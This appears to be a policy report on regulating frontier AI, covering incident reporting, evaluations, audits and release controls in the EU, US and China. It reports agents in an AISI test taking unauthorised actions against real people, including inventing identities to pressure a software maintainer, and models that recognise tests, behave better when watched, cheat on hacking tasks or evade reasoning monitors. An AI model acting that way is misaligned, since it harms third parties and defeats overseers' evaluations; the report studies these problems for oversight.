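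OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and the five-day deadline seems intended for breaches like this one. But the Code does not define when a breach is "serious", and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that it leaves the criteria for reporting incidents open. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident takes precedence over the Code. It covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, but has no separate category for cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that copying aggregate statistics was none of these, or that a break-in on an Australian server fell outside the Act's scope. EconoTimes calls the model a research model, so OpenAI could also argue that it was not yet on the EU market.

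If OpenAI won that argument, the breach might still be what the Code calls a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Developers must update a Model Report when a near miss materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office would then learn about the breach, but only after a "reasonable" time, which has no fixed limit.

Australia's planned standards would solve most of this by requiring rapid notice of "misaligned behavior", whether or not anyone gets hurt. They would also produce a large number of minor reports, since agents often do things their developers did not intend. Aviation handles such reports through NASA, which collects about 100,000 confidential safety reports a year from American pilots, controllers and others, and passes the patterns it finds to the aviation regulator. An AI regulator could handle near misses the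 same way and reserve the short deadlines for cases in which an agent enters someone else's system.

The public would learn little from incident reports in any case. All three states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws and will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting with California on 1 January 2027. Since only a few companies build frontier models, officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep a summary anonymous.

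### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. In California, an employee who sues has to show only that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

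These protections cover only staff whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, though older state laws protect other workers who report illegal conduct. SB 53's protections also have the same gap as its reporting duty. An OpenAI employee who told California's attorney general about the Medicare breach might have had no protection under the law, because the breach was neither a catastrophic risk nor, on its own, a violation.

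The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers more broadly. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter still saw gaps and recommended a dedicated whistleblowing channel at the AI Office, which has since opened one.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels inform the public rather than the regulator. The AI Act requires labels on deepfakes, and since 2 December 2026 it has also required developers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. A mark can be a signed note in the file's data or a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. More than 180 organisations signed a separate code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission.

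The marks work less well when people try to avoid them. A screenshot leaves out the note stored in the file's data, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually turn off the marking.

### Impact assessments for high-risk uses

Some duties fall on the organisations that use a high-risk system rather than on its developer. From 2 December 2027, certain users must assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance.

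A city that wants software to decide which families qualify for housing support, for example, would have to describe where the software fits into its process, how long and how often the city will use it, which groups it will affect, and what harm they could suffer. The city would also have to say who will oversee the software's results and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how families can complain. It would then send this information to the national authority that supervises such systems.

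The AI Office wrote a draft template for these assessments with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency, and the Commission published it in November 2026. Uuk reports that organisations can comment until 15 January 2027 and will have to use the final version. The Commission plans to turn the template into an automated online tool. A standard form makes it easier to compare assessments from many cities, but it also makes it easier for busy officials to paste in the same answers each time.

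The duty to do an assessment generally doesn't apply to private employers that use AI to rank job applicants, although hiring is one of the best-known high-risk uses. The city depends on the software's maker for most of what it knows about errors and bias.

### Whether developers comply

Researchers have mostly measured how much developers disclose, which is related to compliance but not the same. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said which abilities would make it pause development. California requires neither, so a framework that scored 20% could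 still be legal.

Disclosure also declined before the state laws took effect. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had revised their criteria. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The state laws now require developers to publish the report for a covered model by the time of release.

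The clearest test of California's law so far came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it may have benefited from its own unclear wording.

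Compliance with the incident rules is even harder to judge from outside, because the reports are confidential. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. These questions suggest that any reports the Commission had received did not contain all of this information, though they don't prove that either company withheld a report it was required to file.

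### Who writes the standards

The American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named a particular hacking test in 2023 would be of little use today, because the best models would pass it easily. Requiring developers to publish the results of whatever tests they run avoids this problem and lets outsiders notice when one company drops a test that its rivals still use.

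Critics object that companies write the standards they have to meet. Under the state laws, a large developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. A company that commits to five specific safeguards can violate any of them, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate measures."

The Code reduces this problem by specifying much of what a framework must contain. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates models, has drafted a framework outline that marks which parts come from the Code, so developers can check their own frameworks for omissions. But industry practice also shaped the Code. Stelling and colleagues compared a 2025 draft of the Code with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This makes the Code realistic,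 but it also means few of its measures were new to the industry.

The objection is strongest against frameworks, where the developer sets the threshold, the safeguard and the meaning of both. It is weaker against model reports and incident reports, because legislators decide what those must contain and can be as specific as they like. New York has gone furthest among the states in allowing for more specific requirements. Its office can consider extra reporting requirements by regulation, so it could try to make developers disclose a breach like the one in Australia without a new statute.

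## Testing and auditing AI systems

A regulator can check what developers report about their own models by testing the models or auditing the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Compulsory audits of frontier developers are much newer. Illinois will be the first American state to require them, starting in 2028.

### How an evaluation runs

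Testers start by choosing a danger and narrowing it until they can build a test for it. "Cyber offence" is too broad, but they can test whether a model can take over a well-defended company network without human help. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy for this purpose with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build. AISI's earlier networks had a deliberate weak point for models to find, but Zero Energy had none.

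Biological dangers are harder to test, because testers cannot let volunteers make a real pathogen. They can instead run uplift studies on harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft of American guidance on such studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Testers then need access to the right version of the model. The public version of a closed model usually has filters that block dangerous requests, so testing it measures the filters as well as the model. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026. The American centre CAISSI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence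 (CAISSI)*, but it needs no agreement to test an open model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published under the centre's old name, staff downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran it on their own servers.

A model may score poorly only because the testers used it badly, so they have to draw out its full ability by giving it suitable tools, enough time and well-written instructions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that its own set-up worked. But it did not remove the model's trained refusals of some requests, though anyone who downloads the weights can do so.

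Limits on computing can also hide a model's abilities. In one series of tests, AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results can be compared over several years. AISI acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the best models can do.

Scoring is fairly simple in hacking tests, where the model has to find a hidden string of characters. A model can still cheat by getting the string without using the skill being tested. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing a result, though a more capable model might hide its cheating better.

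The testers also have to estimate how much chance could have affected the scores. The table gives some of CAISI's results as percentages, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| 285 hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
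| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| Fixing real software bugs (public test) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 4.9 points higher than Mythos Preview. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.9 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so this result doesn't show which model is better. On the browser flaws, Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by 35.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, which is too large a lead to plausibly be due to chance.

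Testers don't yet report uncertainty consistently. The error bars in CAISI's chart of the browser test for GLM-5.2 show one standard error. Two weeks later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide, in its chart for another Chinese model. An official who compared the two charts without reading the captions could easily misjudge how certain each result was.

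Careful evaluators report the conditions of a test along with its result. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's own, and only when the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

Finally, somebody has to act on the result. Agreeing on the response before the test helps, because nobody yet knows whom it will hurt. A regulator could decide, for instance, that a developer must tighten the security of its weights if the model takes over the network even once in ten runs. A model with a 20% chance of success per run would trigger that rule about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). AISI has no power to set such a rule. It said its results supported OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, but it published them on 1 December,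 about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

### What government testers have found

In British tests, AI models' hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Results on longer tests improved even faster. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

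By November two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its true success rate is still uncertain, since a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The exact rate matters little, though, because an attacker who fails can try again for about $168.

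Open models are some months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on ten runs of a long attack called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the long attack. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI's separate tests also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and Opus 4.6 was released four months before it. This agreement makes the estimate more credible, though AISI warns that its set-up probably slightly understates what open models can do.

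Governments can use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a given ability, but it varies between models and tests. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help an attacker. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks but didn't state a criminal purpose, it never refused. A regulator that ran only the first test would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

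Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI identified. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

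AISI had made some of this more likely, because faulty instructions in several runs made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so AISI's security team noticed the problem only when general monitoring detected unusual traffic. The institute now has to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. Cutting a model off from the internet would be safer but would make the test less realistic, and any regulator that tests hacking agents will face the same choice.

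### Auditing the company

A test shows what a model does under certain conditions, while an audit examines how the company handles the model, including whether it ran the tests it had promised, who can copy the weights, and what happened after a bad result. Testing the in-house model in the invented case above would show that it can break into networks. An audit might show that 300 employees can use it and that nobody checks what they do with it.

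METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that combined testing and auditing. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited text of their reasoning. The pilot therefore covered models that a regulator would miss if its powers began only when a model was released.

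METR has also reviewed a company's safety argument, which can expose gaps in reasoning that a test score alone cannot. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the danger of its models automating AI research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. The updated review took into account revisions that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

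From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This will make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework. But if auditors use that framework as their standard, they will have little to check where its promises are vague. An annual audit works better for a company's procedures than for its models, since a developer may release several models between one audit and the next. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but they have no legal duty to do so.

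Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

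OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for "embedded assessors" from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as evaluations of its models. Having assessors inside the company should make it easier to see how staff use the results.

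The power to redact is reasonable if it is used to protect trade secrets or withhold instructions for an attack. It becomes a problem when readers can't tell whether the missing text would have changed the conclusion. METR addressed this in its four-company report by stating that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Delay is harder to remedy, because even an accurate warning may be too late for anyone who wanted to stop a release if it arrives six weeks afterward.

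Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are also less independent than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end their access because it dislikes their findings. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to renew its arrangements with outside evaluators. One non-profit organisation, METR, is working at both companies, so much of the outside scrutiny depends on it.

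The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is a slight overstatement, since governments also test models. The paper proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### What a thousand clean trials prove

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to help someone make a weapon, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

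(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. In ten million uses of the same kind, a limit of 0.3% still allows up to 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

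Whether this matters depends on how serious the harm is. A company might tolerate 30,000 rude replies, but even one reply that helps someone start an epidemic would be unacceptable.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the testers asked 50 different questions 20 times each, they might learn little more than from 50 trials, and the limit would be about 6%. Real users will also think of questions that the testers didn't, and some will keep trying for weeks.

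The result is weaker still if the model recognises some of the tests. If it always behaves well in those tests, and otherwise fails at the same rate as in real use, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises to roughly 0.003 / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of tests it recognises.

| Share of the 1,000 tests recognised | 95% limit on the failure rate in real use | Failures possible in ten million uses |
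|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Half | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 90% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 30% | 3 million |
| All | No limit | Any number |

In practice nobody knows *r*. Testers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but the model may detect other tests without mentioning them. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes it harder to interpret improvements from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but better behaviour in tests could mean that a model has improved, has become better at detecting tests, or both.

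In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to separate these explanations by suppressing patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that recognising the test had been improving its results.

A model can also look worse when it believes it is in a fictional scenario, because it may do things it would avoid if it thought the people it was deceiving were real. AISI could not determine how far the agents in its July incident believed this.

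An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI regulators could likewise examine records of real use, while protecting users' privacy, or build tests from real tasks so that a model has fewer clues that it is in a test. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

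None of this casts much doubt on a finding that a model has a dangerous ability. A model can hide a skill by failing on purpose, but if it breaks into a hardened network and the testers have ruled out cheating, it has the skill. Testers can therefore be much surer that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful precedent. Since July 2023, it has forbidden employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell job applicants about the tool.

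The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 / 30 = 0.7. The federal agencies that enforce US employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

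Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. A company that thinks a manager makes the real decision can choose not to publish anything, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is breaking the law.

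The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which made little sense because rejected applicants may never hear about the software. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

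Even an employer that obeyed the law might have produced an audit of limited value. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and built software to automate the work. They identified problems with the reliability of the data, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio. Both work for a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in the rules, but auditors without that interest would face the same problems.

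Several of the lessons apply to frontier models. A company that believes a law doesn't cover it should have to tell the regulator and explain why. The law should specify what auditors may see, what evidence they must collect, and what a company must do after a bad result. The regulator should repeat some of the auditors' checks.

Hidden users are a less serious problem at the frontier. A city can't easily find every employer that uses hiring software, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and compute and revenue thresholds leave them less room to argue that a law doesn't cover them. Frontier audits will be harder in other ways. Hiring software produces thousands of similar decisions that an auditor can compare, and the impact ratio is at least easy to calculate. No comparable figure exists for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control.

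### Whether the science is ready for binding tests

Opponents of binding tests argue that the science behind them is too immature. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Even a statute that named Zero Energy as its standard test would already be out of date. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed test, then cite the passing result in court after an accident.

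International guidance is also at an early stage. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice document in July 2026.

Supporters of binding tests reply that the science of AI testing stays immature because nobody has to use it. In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that their medicines worked. Randomised trials already existed, but companies often relied on doctors' testimonials. The requirement gave companies a reason to pay for trials and researchers a reason to improve the methods. Jake Taylor, who established the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them,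 and calls for standard public tests.

New York City's law only partly supports this reply. It created demand for audits, and companies built tools to supply them. But the law required little more than a simple ratio and the city rarely checked the results, so auditors had little reason to develop anything better. The drug regulator, by contrast, had scientists who could reject a poor trial and the power to keep the medicine off the market. Legal demand probably improves the science only when the law requires demanding tests and someone competent checks the results.

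Some binding duties need less mature science than others. A law could already require developers to give government testers a version of each frontier model without its safeguards, and to take specified precautions if the model shows a listed dangerous ability. If testers bypass a model's safeguards in twelve out of twelve attempts, that is enough evidence to act on, but a law that treated a clean result as proof of safety would be much harder to defend.

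## Controlling whether a model may be released

AISI could not have postponed the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, whatever its tests had found. China's regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, and in June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Controls like these differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator never replies.

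### From notice to a ban

| Control | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody has to prove anything; the developer only informs the regulator | Release goes ahead | Model reports under the American state laws |
| Waiting period with testing | The regulator has to find a problem before time runs out | Release goes ahead when the period ends | American drug law from 1938 to 1962 |
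| Power to block through a court | The regulator has to persuade a judge that the model is too dangerous | Release goes ahead | A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 |
| Licence | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market | American drug law since 1962 |
| Ban | No proof helps the developer, which would need a change in the law | The model stays illegal | The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

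This order is rough, because a waiting period delays every covered model by a few weeks, while a power to go to court does not affect most models but may stop one for good. Governments also combine the two. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and the government must then go to court to stop the deal. The industry-funded body that Hassabis proposed would begin with a voluntary review, which could eventually become something close to a licence.

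When a regulator is short of staff, it matters a great deal whether companies can release models without explicit approval. If a 36-person unit falls behind, a waiting period lets untested models be released, while a licence requirement delays harmless ones. The United States has tried both approaches with drugs. From 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally had 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, doubted the safety of a sedative called thalidomide. She kept telling the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

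### China's filing system

China calls its system "filing", which sounds like notice, but in practice it works as a licence for public chatbots. A developer goes through four steps:

1. It works out whether the rules cover its service. They cover public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which takes in most general chatbots.
2. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. This duty began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, and the law firm Han Kun explains that rules on synthetic media extended it in 2023.
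3. It assesses the security of its model, either itself or through a hired tester.
4. It sends the results to the agency's local office, which does its own checks and passes the application to the national agency. If the national agency accepts it, the service gets a filing number and can open to the public.

According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app, unless it fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy.

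The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. In September and October, the agency accepted 133 services and its local offices registered 224 apps. Services already online must display the name and number of the model they use. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the number of filed services at 748 at the end of 2025, so the agency accepted more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

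China's cybersecurity standards committee described the security assessment in a 2024 technical document, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The developer must also check samples of its training data for illegal content.

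A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Officials can tolerate that error rate for inaccurate or offensive replies, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. The tests also don't measure whether a model can break into a network, so the hacking model in the invented case above might pass easily if it avoided forbidden political content.

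The agency can take down unfiled services, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). By July 2026, one enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Many of these were probably small apps that had never applied. The agency announces only the services it accepts, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has rejected or why.

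### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

Under the voluntary scheme in the White House order of 2 June 2026, the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", companies that get the model early and that the government helps to choose. The public launch may come weeks after that. The order gives the government's testers no new power to stop the release, even if they find something alarming.

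Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power that it already had. It sent Anthropic a letter forbidding the company to let any foreign national use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban also applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

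The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

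Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much less serious. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could yet make a model's safeguards impossible to get around, so the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

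The letter took effect without a hearing, so no independent party had to decide which account was right before the models went offline. On 26 June Commerce let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*), and public access was back by 1 July.

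OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

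In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish it. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, so the review does not cover the strongest Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

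Critics from different political camps think the arrangement amounts to mandatory government approval. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls it a de facto licensing system, and Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, makes the case at more length. Conner's argument is that the government decides which models count, helps choose who gets them early, and has told one company when it could launch, while developers considering whether to decline know what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's June argument that the supposedly voluntary order created an involuntary approval system.

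The administration can point out that its order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. It says the letter to Anthropic dealt with a specific flaw in one product. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of a licensing system. But OpenAI held back a finished model until officials approved it, two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's. From the company's side, that is hard to distinguish from waiting for a licence.

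If it is a licence, the legal basis is weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits for models without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The letter to Anthropic relied on export control law, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners from every country.

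It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Its best argument for treating model access as an export may be distillation, because someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not enough. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it.

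Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the government's authority plausible, partly because the answers themselves might count as controlled information if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted that existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

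A licensing statute would also face a constitutional objection. American courts are suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. Whether model weights count as speech is unclear, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include such protections either way. Including them would bring a licensing system closer to the court-based option in the table.

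The framework's secrecy makes all this harder to judge. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September for information about the framework, including its legal basis and which companies take part. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release anything. Officials have a good reason to keep the NSA's hacking tests classified, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. That reason does not apply to the participants' names or the framework's legal basis.

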